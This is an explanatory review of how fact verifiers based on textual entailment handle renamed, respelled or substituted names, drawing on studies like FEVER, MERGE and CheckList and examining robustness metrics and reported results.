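# How changes to names and spelling affect fact verifiers based on textual entailment

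## What is an entailment-based fact verifier, and how is its handling of names tested?

An entailment-based fact verifier is a program that compares a claim with a piece of evidence and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not containing enough information to decide. It performs the checking step in automated fact-checking systems, using a method from natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying how one text bears on the truth of another. Most claims people want to check concern a particular person or place, so a verifier's reliability depends a good deal on how it handles names. It has to distinguish a misspelled surname, which still refers to the same person, from a different surname, which refers to someone else, even though the two changes can look much alike.

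### From inference to verdicts

An NLI system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives one of three answers. *Understanding Roles and Entities* (Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral, 2019) defines them. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true. Contradiction means that the hypothesis can never be true if the premise is. Neutral means that the hypothesis could be either true or false given the premise.

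*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its first training set large enough for neural networks, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For example, the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", while a caption about a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road".

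A verifier makes the same comparison, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. It labels entailment "supported", contradiction "refuted", and neutral "not enough information".

Most research on such verifiers uses the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset. To create its 185,445 claims, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write short claims based on sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and then alter them, for instance by paraphrasing them, negating them or replacing an entity with a similar or dissimilar one. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim a verdict and recorded the sentences that justified it. Because some alterations replaced entities, verifiers trained on FEVER have already been trained on claims that name the wrong person or place.

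*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) says that a key difference between FEVER and other entailment tasks, such as NLI, is that a FEVER system must first find its evidence. The baseline system of Thorne and colleagues retrieved documents, selected sentences from them and passed these to an entailment model. One of the two entailment models they tried came from NLI research, and they picked it for its high score on SNLI. The best version of the whole pipeline gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, and on only 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" verdict had to come with the right evidence.

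Changes to names can also harm retrieval. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, describe attacks that make the search less precise by replacing a name with an uncommon alias or a generic word ("university" for "Harvard University"). Tests of the verdict step supply the evidence directly, so their results concern only the comparison of two given texts. A complete system could do worse, since a misspelt name might prevent it from finding the evidence.

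FEVER records no evidence sentences for claims labelled "not enough information", so anyone who trains an entailment model on them has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried a sentence from the nearest Wikipedia page and, alternatively, a random sentence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports that the choice of training evidence can matter a great deal. On hard cases with evidence from the same document, SciBERT (a BERT variant for scientific text) recognised 73.1% of the "not enough information" claims when its training examples paired such claims with non-justifying sentences from a cited document, 21.6% when they used random irrelevant sentences, and none when they used an empty placeholder. RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, was less sensitive, though the placeholder still brought it down to 52.6%. When a claim names the wrong person, "not enough information"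 is often the right verdict, and a model can miss it because of the evidence its developers chose for that class in training rather than because of how it handles names.

### The models under test, and how a name reaches them

The tests use two kinds of model. The older kind is a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT, a language model that developers train further on labelled claims. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) use the usual setup, in which they join the claim and the evidence with a separator token, run the sequence through BERT and feed the final representation to an output layer that assigns one of the three verdicts.

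The newer sort of verifier is a large language model that receives the task as a written prompt. Mamta and Cocarascu tested three (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all small by current standards). The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions and definitions of the verdicts. The few-shot prompt added two worked examples per verdict, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to think step by step. On unedited FEVER claims, BERT reached 94% accuracy and the prompted models between 57% and 84%. These very different starting points complicate any comparison of how much accuracy each sort loses when the claims are edited.

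Both sorts use a tokeniser, which cuts the input into subwords from a fixed vocabulary, and the model maps each subword to a vector. Tokenisers tend to keep frequent names whole and split rarer ones. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) note that "Nancy" is one token for BERT but "N" followed by "ancy" for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Subwords are still the most common scheme, according to *LongTail-Swap* (2025), although some recent architectures work directly on characters.

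A misspelt name can thus change more for the model than a letter or two. The tokeniser may split "Novka" into different pieces from "Novak", with different vectors, and it does not mark the two as variants of one surname. An unlucky split can also make a name begin with a common preposition. *What's in a Name?* (2020), a study of BERT-based models under name replacement, found that the tokeniser splits "Tobey" into "To" and "bey" and "Injuin" into "In" and "juin".

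How much the splitting matters in general is unclear. An and Rudinger found that the number of pieces in a first name affected model behaviour on questions about social situations, even with race and gender held constant. *What's in a Name?* found no significant effect of the number of pieces on grammar correction accuracy. Neither result comes from fact verification.

### Four edits to a name

An invented example can distinguish the edits that matter. If the evidence is "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss in Graz" and the claim is "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss", the evidence supports the claim.

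| Edit | Evidence | Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint renaming | Maria Okafor taught Jana Weiss in Graz | Maria Okafor taught Jana Weiss | Supported |
| Respelling | Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss in Graz | Maria Novka taught Jana Weiss | Supported |
| Entity substitution | Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss in Graz | Maria Huber taught Jana Weiss | Not enough information |
| Role swap | Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss in Graz | Jana Weiss taught Maria Novak | Not enough information |

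Edits are usually divided into surface and semantic perturbations. A surface perturbation changes wording or spelling but keeps the meaning. A semantic perturbation changes the content of the claim relative to the evidence, so the right verdict may change. Joint renaming is strictly neither, because replacing Maria Okafor with Maria Novak in both texts changes what each text means but not the relation between them. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, classify their own NLI test in the same way. They replace nouns, verbs and adjectives that the premise and hypothesis share, and say that this changes the meaning but preserves the reasoning, syntax and word overlap.

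The new name has to replace the old one at every mention, and it must not already belong to someone else in the text. For example, renaming Novak to Weiss would give the teacher and pupil the same surname. In its tests with person names, *What's in a Name?* also matched the gender of the new name to that of the old one, which keeps the pronouns correct.

In some tasks, even a careful renaming should change the answer. An and Rudinger point out that "What year was Adam Smith born?" and "What year was Bessie Smith born?" have different answers. A verifier that is given the evidence should keep the same verdict, because the renaming changes the name in both the evidence and the claim.

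With respelling, the label in the table depends on a judgement about what the writer meant. A reader who sees "Maria Novka" next to evidence about Maria Novak will probably assume a typo, but there could be a real Maria Novka. Ordinary words do not have this problem, since "tuaght" can hardly be anything except "taught". The closer a respelling is to another real name, the weaker the case for requiring "supported", and "not enough information" may only be a cautious answer.

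Entity substitution usually does not produce a claim that the evidence refutes. For example, evidence that Novak taught Weiss leaves open whether Huber also taught Weiss, because a pupil can have more than one teacher. Thorne and colleagues gave FEVER's annotators a similar rule. If a sentence calls Shakira a Colombian singer, annotators should label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", because people can hold two nationalities. Refuting the claim would require more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

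Place names can also make the correct label ambiguous. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and one about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Some relations remove this ambiguity because they allow only one answer. A person has one birthplace, so evidence that Novak was born in Graz refutes the claim that she was born in Linz. A test that gives every substituted name the same label will therefore mark some correct answers as errors, and its builder has to consider the relation as well as the name. Mitra and colleagues labelled all their pairs with changed person and place names neutral, but chose between neutral and contradiction by hand for changed numbers and dates.

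Researchers can also substitute names in the evidence and leave the claim unchanged. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* concerns training data. For testing, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a language model to identify the entities in the evidence that are relevant to the claim and generate replacements of a similar type. For example, Yemen becomes Oman and March 2025 becomes March 2026.

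A role swap keeps every word of the claim but reverses who did what to whom. Mitra and colleagues built such pairs from verbs that accept the same kind of participant in two roles, such as "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle", and labelled them neutral. The correct label depends on the verb. With "met", the evidence would still support the swapped claim, and with "is older than", it would refute it.

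### How researchers score the answers

The simplest measure is accuracy before and after the edit, but it can miss changes that cancel out. If a verifier judges 100 claims and an edit makes five correct verdicts wrong and five wrong verdicts correct, accuracy stays the same even though ten verdicts have changed. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changes after the edit, includes all ten and is 10% in this example.

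The meaning of a flip depends on the edit. Joint renaming and respelling leave the correct verdict unchanged, so every flip is an inconsistency, even if the new verdict is correct. In the example above, entity substitution and role swap change the correct verdict from "supported" to something else, so a verifier whose verdict does not flip has missed the change.

A single replacement name may give an unusually high or low score, so many tests try several names per item. The number tried is called the budget. For each test item, *What's in a Name?* draws names at random from a list of the right type, substitutes each in turn and scores the model's output. It then collects the lowest-scoring variant of each item into a worst-case dataset and the highest-scoring variant into a best-case dataset. The gap between the results on the two datasets shows how much the choice of name alone can change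 performance. The budget was 50 for most tasks and 10 for question answering.

The same study defines stability as the share of items whose prediction stays the same under every replacement within the budget. Stability does not measure correctness, so a verifier that answered "supported" to everything would be perfectly stable under joint renaming but useless for checking facts.

Attack success rate is a common score in work on deliberate attacks, but also the least consistently calculated. Mamta and Cocarascu describe it as the percentage of adversarial examples that successfully attack the model. In their results for typing errors, BERT's accuracy falls from 94.01% to 75.03%, and they report a success rate of 20.18%. That is almost exactly the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, and most of their other figures for BERT fit the same formula. If they had counted every wrong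 verdict on an edited claim as a success, the rate would have been 24.97%. A third method is to measure the share of claims the model first got right that it now gets wrong, which gives a higher figure than the relative fall whenever the edit also corrects some mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that the field still lacks standard models, metrics and perturbation budgets, so success rates from different papers cannot be compared without checking how each was calculated.

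Pattern accuracy combines consistency with correctness. Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023), in *SpaceNLI*, introduced it for NLI problems about location, which they generated by filling 160 sentence patterns with 200 different sets of noun phrases each. A pattern counts as solved only if the model is right on at least a set share t of its variants:

PA(t) = (number of patterns with at least a share t of variants right) ÷ (number of patterns)

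A pattern accuracy of 50% at a threshold of 0.90 means that, for half of the patterns, the model classified at least 90% of the variants correctly. In a test of names, one claim and all its renamed versions serve as a pattern. At a threshold of 1, a pattern counts as correct only if the model classifies every variant correctly, so the score equals worst-case accuracy over the same variants.

The choice of threshold can change how models rank. In the tests of Abzianidze and colleagues, one version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, had the best ordinary accuracy, 66.5% against 57.8% for ALBERT. At a threshold of 0.95, ALBERT was ahead, with 48.1% against 44.4%, because many of the DeBERTa model's correct answers came from patterns that it solved only some of the time. The tests used NLI models on spatial sentences, and the replacements were mostly common nouns, so the figures illustrate the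 measure but can't be used to predict how a verifier treats surnames.

### Why the number of replacements matters

Worst-case accuracy and stability can never rise as the budget grows, because each further replacement is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. Suppose that each replacement flips a verdict with probability p, independently of the others. An item then keeps its verdict through all B replacements with probability (1 − p)^B. If p is 1%, about 60% of items keep their verdict through 50 replacements, so a model that rarely changes its verdict appears to fail on about 40% of items. If p is 0.3%, about 86% of items keep their verdict.

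The budget alone can produce such differences. A model with a 1% flip probability per replacement would show a stability of about 90% with ten replacements, 60% with 50 and 13% with 200. *What's in a Name?* reports a stability of 86.8% for BERT when organisation names change in a paraphrase task. If the replacements are independent, that corresponds to a flip probability of just under 0.3% per replacement.

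Pattern accuracy is less strict with a threshold below 1. With 50 replacements, for example, an item passes a threshold of 0.95 if at most two variants go wrong. If the model gets the item right at first and the flip probability is 1%, the item has about a 99% chance of passing.

Independence is a convenient assumption, but probably a false one. Some claims lie so close to the model's decision boundary that almost any new name may change the verdict, while others keep their verdict whatever the name. If 13% of the items flip half the time and the rest never do, stability over 50 replacements is 87%, about the same as with a uniform flip probability of 0.3%. But a single random replacement then changes 6.5% of the verdicts, more than twenty times as many as in the uniform case. A second run with ten replacements per item would distinguish the two cases, because stability would stay at 87%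 if only a few items were fragile and rise to 97% if all items were equally likely to flip.

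## Does the verdict hold when a name is replaced in both claim and evidence?

Replacing a name in both the claim and the evidence should be easy for a verifier to handle, because the two texts still share as many words as before. A limited literature search found no study that renames people or places this way for a FEVER verifier, and none that compares names by origin or gender on an NLI model, though such studies may exist. The closest evidence comes from paraphrase detection, NLI tests that replace ordinary words, and tasks in which a model extracts facts from a passage.

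### Company names in paraphrase detection

*What's in a Name?* labels one of its results "NLI", but the task was paraphrase detection with company names. The model classified whether two sentences meant the same thing. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about fact verification with names of people or places. It is still relevant because the set-up is similar, with a fine-tuned BERT classifier that takes two texts together and assigns a label.

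The researchers tagged organisation names with spaCy, a language-processing library, corrected the tags by hand and kept the 218 test pairs that had an organisation name in both sentences. For each pair, they drew 50 names at random from the Fortune 500 list of large American companies and searched among them for the best and worst replacements.

BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.82 on the original pairs, 79.90 on the worst versions and 90.03 on the best. Stability was 86.8%, so about 29 of the 218 pairs changed label at least once.

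An ordinary renaming does less harm than the worst-case score suggests. Across ten rounds of random renaming, BERT's average F1 was 85.53, slightly above its original score. So renaming did not make BERT less accurate overall, but it did make some of its answers depend on an irrelevant name. Replacing Facebook with Microsoft in both sentences made BERT reject a true paraphrase. A different name could also have corrected BERT's error in a pair it had wrongly rejected.

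The same study found much lower stability in coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Only 12.86% of predictions stayed the same through every change of a person's name. For example, after "Chris Hill" was changed to "Sam Rusnock", the model treated Rusnock and "Speaker Gingrich" as the same man. But a coreference model outputs a set of groupings for a document, which can change in many more ways than a yes-or-no label. A verifier chooses among three verdicts, so the paraphrase figure is the better guide to how stable its verdicts might be.

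The study tested place names only in grammar correction. Stability was 63.4% for country names and 75% for person names, but the difference is uncertain because the country test had only 82 sentences. In one sentence, replacing Greece with Oman and Bulgaria with Venezuela led the model to change a correct "relies" to "rely" several words later.

Replacing person names hardly affected question answering. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT's score fell from 82.0 to 81.9.

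### Person names in pairs of questions

The closest test with person names also concerns paraphrases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing specific behaviours of a language model. One of its tests takes two questions from the website Quora and changes the same name in both. For example, "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?" become questions about Nicole Perez. The change should not affect the model's answer on whether the questions are duplicates. BERT failed on 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa on 9.4%. A case counted as a failure only if the answer changed and the model's probability shifted by more than 0.1, so the share of answers that changed may be higher.

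CheckList has a matching test for places. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) lists it with the rationale that a location shared by both questions is irrelevant to the answer. That holds for most paraphrases but not always for inference. An NLI template in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) pairs the premise that someone lives in a city with the hypothesis that the person lives in a country. If the evidence places Novak in Graz and the claim places her in Austria, a tester can replace Graz with Linz but not with Lyon. A tester who renames places in both texts therefore has to preserve geographical relations as well as the type of name.

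The templates in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* also put the same person's name in premise and hypothesis, but they test reasoning about things such as antonyms and events, and the names only fill a slot. Comparing results across names within each template would show whether the verdict holds when the name is replaced in both.

### What might make an answer depend on the name

*What's in a Name?* looked for the cause of the changes but mostly found factors that did not explain them. How often a name appeared in the fine-tuning data did not correlate strongly with performance on the paraphrase task. BERT did better with Goldman, which appeared in four training pairs, and Facebook, which appeared in none, than with Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30. The researchers suspected biases from BERT's earlier training on general text, but did not test this. In their grammar correction test, the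 number of subword tokens in a name did not matter either.

They also tried SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict missing stretches of several tokens, which might suit multi-word names better. They concluded that it was no more robust, but the paraphrase figures are slightly better. Stability rose from 86.8% to 89.9%, and the gap between best and worst F1 shrank from about 10 points to 7.5. On 218 pairs, the rise in stability amounts to about seven pairs, too few to show whether SpanBERT is more robust.

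The errors that names cause in grammar correction seem to depend on the combination of name and sentence rather than on the name alone. The researchers searched about 5,000 first names for ones that consistently harmed grammar correction, but their ten strongest candidates lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on another dataset. Ensembling over several replacement names can therefore help where a list of names to avoid would not.

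### Shared words in natural language inference

MERGE, an NLI test by Zgreabăn and colleagues, replaces words shared by the premise and hypothesis, but these are ordinary words rather than names. Its test items come from SNLI, whose captions mostly describe unnamed people.

The replacements come from language models that predict a hidden word from its context. The researchers kept a suggestion only if it had the same word class as the original, was more probable in both sentences, and did not already occur in the problem. They kept only problems with at least 20 usable suggestions, which left 2,222, and sampled 20 variants at a time. In a manual check of 100 variants, 91% were plausible and kept the right label.

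The main measure is pattern accuracy at a threshold of 0.90, or 18 of 20 variants. The last column below gives the difference between this score and ordinary accuracy on the original problems.

| Model | NLI training data | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on variants (%) | Drop at 0.90 threshold (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT base | SNLI | 89.6 | 88.9 | 4.9 |
| BERT large | SNLI | 87.2 | 87.4 | 4.5 |
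| RoBERTa base | SNLI | 90.1 | 89.2 | 4.5 |
| DeBERTa base | SNLI | 92.1 | 90.7 | 4.9 |
| DeBERTa large | SNLI | 91.9 | 91.0 | 4.9 |
| BART base | SNLI | 90.2 | 89.4 | 4.3 |
| OPT 1.3B | SNLI | 90.5 | 89.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2 large | SNLI | 90.9 | 89.5 | 7.7 |
| RoBERTa large | SNLI, FEVER and two others | 91.4 | 90.5 | 5.0 |
| BART large | SNLI, FEVER and two others | 91.9 | 90.5 | 6.0 |
| Electra large | SNLI, FEVER and two others | 90.6 | 90.0 | 6.5 |
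| XLNet large | SNLI, FEVER and two others | 91.4 | 90.6 | 5.4 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | SNLI, FEVER and two others | 92.2 | 91.2 | 4.8 |

Ordinary accuracy falls by at most 1.4 points, and BERT large gains slightly. The larger drops in the last column come mainly from the stricter measure. Errors also cluster in particular problems. BERT base classified 88.9% of variants correctly. If its errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 61% of problems would pass the threshold, but about 85% did. Most problems therefore keep a correct answer under nearly every replacement. For the rest, the answer either depends on the names or is wrong throughout. Some problems that are wrong throughout have bad labels. Every model misclassified every variant of 31 problems, and only 29% of those problems had a correct label in SNLI.

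Five of the models had FEVER in their training data, and their drops were no smaller than those of most models trained on SNLI alone. They were also larger and had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FEVER. OPT and GPT-2, the two models that process text strictly from left to right, had the biggest drops. Most of today's large language models also work that way, but two small, old models are weak evidence for predicting how they would perform.

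MERGE probably understates the difficulty of names because it leaves out original words that a tokeniser splits into subwords, as happens with many rare surnames. More reassuringly, when the researchers scrambled the letters of the replacement words to make nonsense words, the models did better at very strict thresholds than with any of the real-word replacements. An NLI model may not need to recognise a word to match it across the two texts.

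### Knowledge about an entity and clues in its name

A familiar name may help a model because the model learned facts about the person or place during training, or because it learned statistical associations with the name itself, such as which names tend to be correct answers. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tried to separate these influences in question answering. They renamed the answer entity throughout the passage and question, and changed the answer key to match.

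The new names came from three sources. Names from other answers in the same test set prevent the model from using its knowledge of the original entity but still look typical of the dataset. Names from public databases are real but mostly unfamiliar from the training data. Random strings are not names. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered exactly right, averaged over five sets of replacements for each source.

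| Model and dataset | Original names | Names from same test set | Database names | Random strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| BERT, TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |
| RoBERTa, TriviaQA | 78.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 35.6 |
| SpanBERT, TriviaQA | 79.1 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 51.9 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from the web, RoBERTa and SpanBERT each lost about 11 points when names were replaced with others from the same test set. Yan and colleagues attribute this loss to missing knowledge about the original entity. SpanBERT then lost less than RoBERTa as the replacement names became less familiar, so its advantage seems to lie in handling unusual names. The test doesn't fully separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of unusual names, because a name from the same test set can bring in misleading knowledge about its real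 owner. For example, if a passage about one author is given another author's name, a model with knowledge of the second author may do worse than a model with knowledge of neither.

The small losses on SQuAD agree with the result from *What's in a Name?*, but the larger losses on TriviaQA show that renaming can still hurt question answering. Yan and colleagues point to how the datasets were made. SQuAD's annotators marked answers in passages that contained the evidence. TriviaQA's creators matched questions with passages automatically, and some passages contain the answer string without enough evidence for it. A model trained on such examples may learn to rely on prior information about names. Annotators chose the evidence for FEVER's "supported" and "refuted" claims, which suggests smaller losses for a verifier. But FEVER's claims are about popular Wikipedia pages, and BERT's original training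 text included Wikipedia, so a verifier built on BERT could also get some verdicts right from memory.

Place names caused the most trouble. When names were replaced with others from a database, BERT lost 36.3 points on TriviaQA if the answer was a city, state or country, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too few different places, since TriviaQA's training set had about 12,000 place names and 54,000 person names. In sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues also found that all five systems they tested failed more often when a location was changed than when a person's name was changed.

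Random strings greatly reduced performance on TriviaQA, while scrambled words had little effect in MERGE. The difference may be due to the tasks. To answer "Which author wrote this book?", a model has to find a string in the passage that could be an author's name. A verifier already has the name in the claim and can look for the same string in the evidence, so its task is more like MERGE in this respect.

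A verifier still has to find facts about the named person in the evidence, and relation extraction tests something closer to that. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, tested models that read a document and list the relations between its entities, such as which record label released a song. They replaced each entity's name with that of another entity of the same detailed type from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. For example, they replaced a boy band's name with another boy band's name. If a document used several forms of a name, each form got its own replacement.

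The best model's F1 fell from 79.3 to 57.0. The models mostly missed real relations and seldom predicted false ones. In one typical case, recall fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while precision fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%. A verifier with the same weakness would tend to answer "not enough information" when the evidence supports the claim. The relative loss was about twice as large for relations that spanned several sentences, so claims that need evidence from more than one sentence may be especially vulnerable.

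Meng and colleagues could not say how much of the loss came from missing knowledge and how much from unfamiliar names, because the new entities differed in two ways at once. They were much less prominent in Wikidata, and the share of names that also appeared in the training data fell from 27.3% to 6.9%. Random-argument tests on large language models address a similar question for inference.

Large language models also lost accuracy. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 32.4 to 23.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 16.0 to 13.0. Both models date from early 2024 and did poorly even with the original names, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

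### Names by origin and gender

Yan and colleagues also compared person names from different countries and languages, all in Latin script. On TriviaQA, BERT answered 54.6% of questions correctly with American names, 56.1% with French, 51.9% with Indian, 48.8% with Arabic and 44.8% with Chinese names. The gap between American and Chinese names was 9.8 points for BERT but only 3.9 for SpanBERT, which also coped better with renaming in general.

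Some names are also harder for a model to recognise as names. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced people's names in English news reports with names from populous countries and tested how well models tagged them. BERT's F1 was 99.1 for common American names and 89.8 for Vietnamese ones, almost entirely because it missed more of the Vietnamese names. It scored 92.3 on a deliberately difficult American set, which included names such as Madison and Brown that can also be places or ordinary words.

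Automatic renaming relies on a tagger to find the names. If the tagger finds a Vietnamese name in the claim but misses it in the evidence, the test replaces the name only in the claim, which makes the change an entity substitution instead of a joint renaming. The test may then count a correct change of verdict as an error. Correcting the tags by hand, as in *What's in a Name?*, avoids this problem.

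The gender of a name can strongly affect a model's answer when a sentence goes against a stereotype. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, making the man the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed for "secretary", where the model wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0% of the time.

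Tests that replace men's names only with other men's names, and women's only with women's, cannot detect this effect. Yan and colleagues compared strongly gendered first names with ambiguous ones and found almost no difference in accuracy (72.7% and 72.8% for SpanBERT), but that test did not compare male names with female ones. A better test for a verifier would use claims about jobs and give the person male and female names in both claim and evidence, changing any pronouns to match.

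Newer models still treat names differently. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six locally run language models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, popularity and race. An and Rudinger also linked a name's demographic associations to model behaviour. However, the fill-in-the-blank task includes no evidence for which name is right, so these preferences may not change a verdict when the evidence is clear.

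## Does the verdict hold when only the spelling or form of a name in the claim changes?

Verifiers lose accuracy, sometimes a great deal, when claims contain spelling errors. If the evidence has "Novak" and the claim has "Novka", the model has to match the two names before it can compare anything else. How much of the loss is due to names is unclear, because the main test on FEVER claims misspells words at random and the most detailed studies of aliases concern other tasks.

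### Spelling errors in FEVER claims

Mamta and Cocarascu edited the claims in a FEVER test set of 9,999 items, divided equally among the three verdicts, and left the evidence unchanged. Several of their 16 kinds of edit change spelling. A typo swaps two neighbouring characters, and a separate edit swaps characters within words. Look-alike edits replace letters with similar characters, so that "Annie" becomes "Aññie". Another edit replaces letters with digits or symbols, as in "5candal" for "Scandal". Phonetic edits use a dictionary of misspellings that people have written, such as "wasss" for "was". The look-alike, digit and phonetic edits each come in a 25% and a 50% version.

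The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the fine-tuned BERT classifier and for the most accurate prompted model, Mistral 7B with worked examples in its prompt.

| Edit to the claim | BERT | Few-shot Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94.01 | 83.82 |
| Contractions written out ("didn't" to "did not") | 81.82 | 81.92 |
| Typo | 75.03 | 78.18 |
| Swapped characters | 71.94 | 74.63 |
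| Phonetic spelling, 50% | 64.00 | 78.04 |
| Look-alike characters, 50% | 70.87 | 69.65 |
| Digits or symbols for letters, 50% | 48.65 | 42.98 |

BERT starts ten points ahead of Mistral but falls behind it when the claim contains a typo. The two models differ most on phonetic spellings, where BERT loses 30 points and Mistral loses under 6. Digits lower both models' scores the most. At the 50% setting, each model gets fewer than half of the claims right, compared with a third for random guessing.

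Llama 3 8B was the most fragile of the prompted models. With worked examples, its accuracy fell from 66.63% to 47.59% after character swaps. Instructing Mistral to think step by step raised its accuracy on unedited claims from 72.73% to 81.11%, but its accuracy then fell by 9 points after character swaps, compared with 7 points without the instruction. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the losses may differ in size for current systems.

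Mamta and Cocarascu also grouped claims by the kind of name in them. Few-shot Mistral was right on 85.32% of claims that mention a person, 83.88% of those that mention a location and 83.75% of those that mention an organisation. Few-shot Llama did better on locations (69.62%) than on people (66.79%). These scores are close to each model's accuracy on unedited claims, so they almost certainly come from unedited claims. They suggest that neither claims about people nor claims about places are much harder to verify in general, but they can't show which kind of name lowers accuracy more when it is misspelled.

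Most of the nationality groups are too small to interpret. Zero-shot Llama scored 36.58% on claims about Mexican people and 60.86% on claims about British people, but the Mexican group had only 41 claims. Few-shot Mistral did better on the Mexican group than on the British one.

### How much of the drop comes from the misspelling?

BERT lost 12.2 points when contractions were written out, which is odd because few FEVER claims contain a contraction and the edit leaves the rest unchanged. A drop that large would require more than 1,200 of the 9,999 claims to go from a right verdict to a wrong one.

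Five other mild edits gave BERT almost the same accuracy, between 81% and 82%: introducing contractions, writing numbers as words, breaking subject-verb agreement, repeating a word and replacing adjectives with synonyms. Edits this different are unlikely to do equal damage, so the similar scores probably have some other cause. Preprocessing may be responsible, because in the published examples, claims with swapped characters are also in lower case, and some other edits add spaces around punctuation. The researchers may also have scored only the claims that an edit had changed, and these may have been harder from the start. But that would not explain the score for repeated words, because that edit can change any claim.

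The paper's appendix does not explain the pattern. Mamta and Cocarascu have released their code and data, so someone could settle the question by rerunning the experiment and putting an unedited copy of every claim through the same processing.

Until then, the score for written-out contractions can serve as a rough alternative baseline. Against that baseline, BERT's score drops 6.8 points with a typo instead of 19.0, and 9.9 with character swaps instead of 22.1. Mistral's losses shrink much less, from 5.6 to 3.7 for a typo and from 9.2 to 7.3 for character swaps.

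The change of baseline also affects Mamta and Cocarascu's conclusion that Mistral and Gemma are more resilient than BERT. With the alternative baseline, Mistral still does better than BERT on typos and swaps, but it loses more from look-alike characters (12.3 points against 11.0) and digits (38.9 against 33.2). This correction assumes that every edited set has the same hidden loss, which may be wrong.

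The reported attack success rates need similar care. For BERT, they match the relative fall in accuracy except in the two phonetic rows, where the relative falls are about 27% and 32% but the reported rates are 23.11% and 28.48%. For few-shot Gemma, the first nine rates fit a starting accuracy of about 53.3%, but the table gives 61.25%. For example, a typo lowers Gemma's accuracy from 61.25% to 49.00%, a relative fall of 20%, but the reported rate is 8.12%. The paper's finding that few-shot Gemma is the most robust model for most edits depends partly on these rates.

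Gemma's results are also inconsistent between tables. In the main results, it scores 77.44% without worked examples and 61.25% with them. By subgroup, its scores are mostly in the 60s without examples and in the high 70s with them, so the columns are probably swapped in one of the tables.

Even a corrected drop would not measure the effect of typos in names alone. Mamta and Cocarascu chose the words to edit at random, which they list as a limitation because many of those words may not matter for the verdict. Suppose a third of the typos fall in a name. A loss of 6.8 points could then mean that typos in names lower the score by about 20 points and other typos have no effect, or that all typos lower it equally. To tell which, a tester would have to misspell only the name in one copy of each claim and only an ordinary word in another.

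### How damaged words move the verdict

When these changes cause errors, the wrong verdict often seems to be "not enough information". Mamta and Cocarascu give five examples of claims with look-alike characters, with the zero-shot verdicts of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For the four claims that the evidence supports or refutes, all 12 verdicts changed after the edit, ten of them to "not enough information".

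In one of the four, the edit changed only a name. The original claim was that Benjamin Franklin was born in 1790, and all three models correctly refuted it. After Greek, Armenian and Hebrew characters replaced some of the letters in "Benjamin", all three verdicts changed to "not enough information".

Results are more mixed for the examples with swapped characters. The few-shot models changed 12 of their 15 verdicts, five to "not enough information", four to "refuted" and three to "supported". For instance, Llama and Mistral correctly judged that the evidence supported "John S. McCain Jr. went to school", but both answered "not enough information" when the claim began with "jhon .s mccain jr.".

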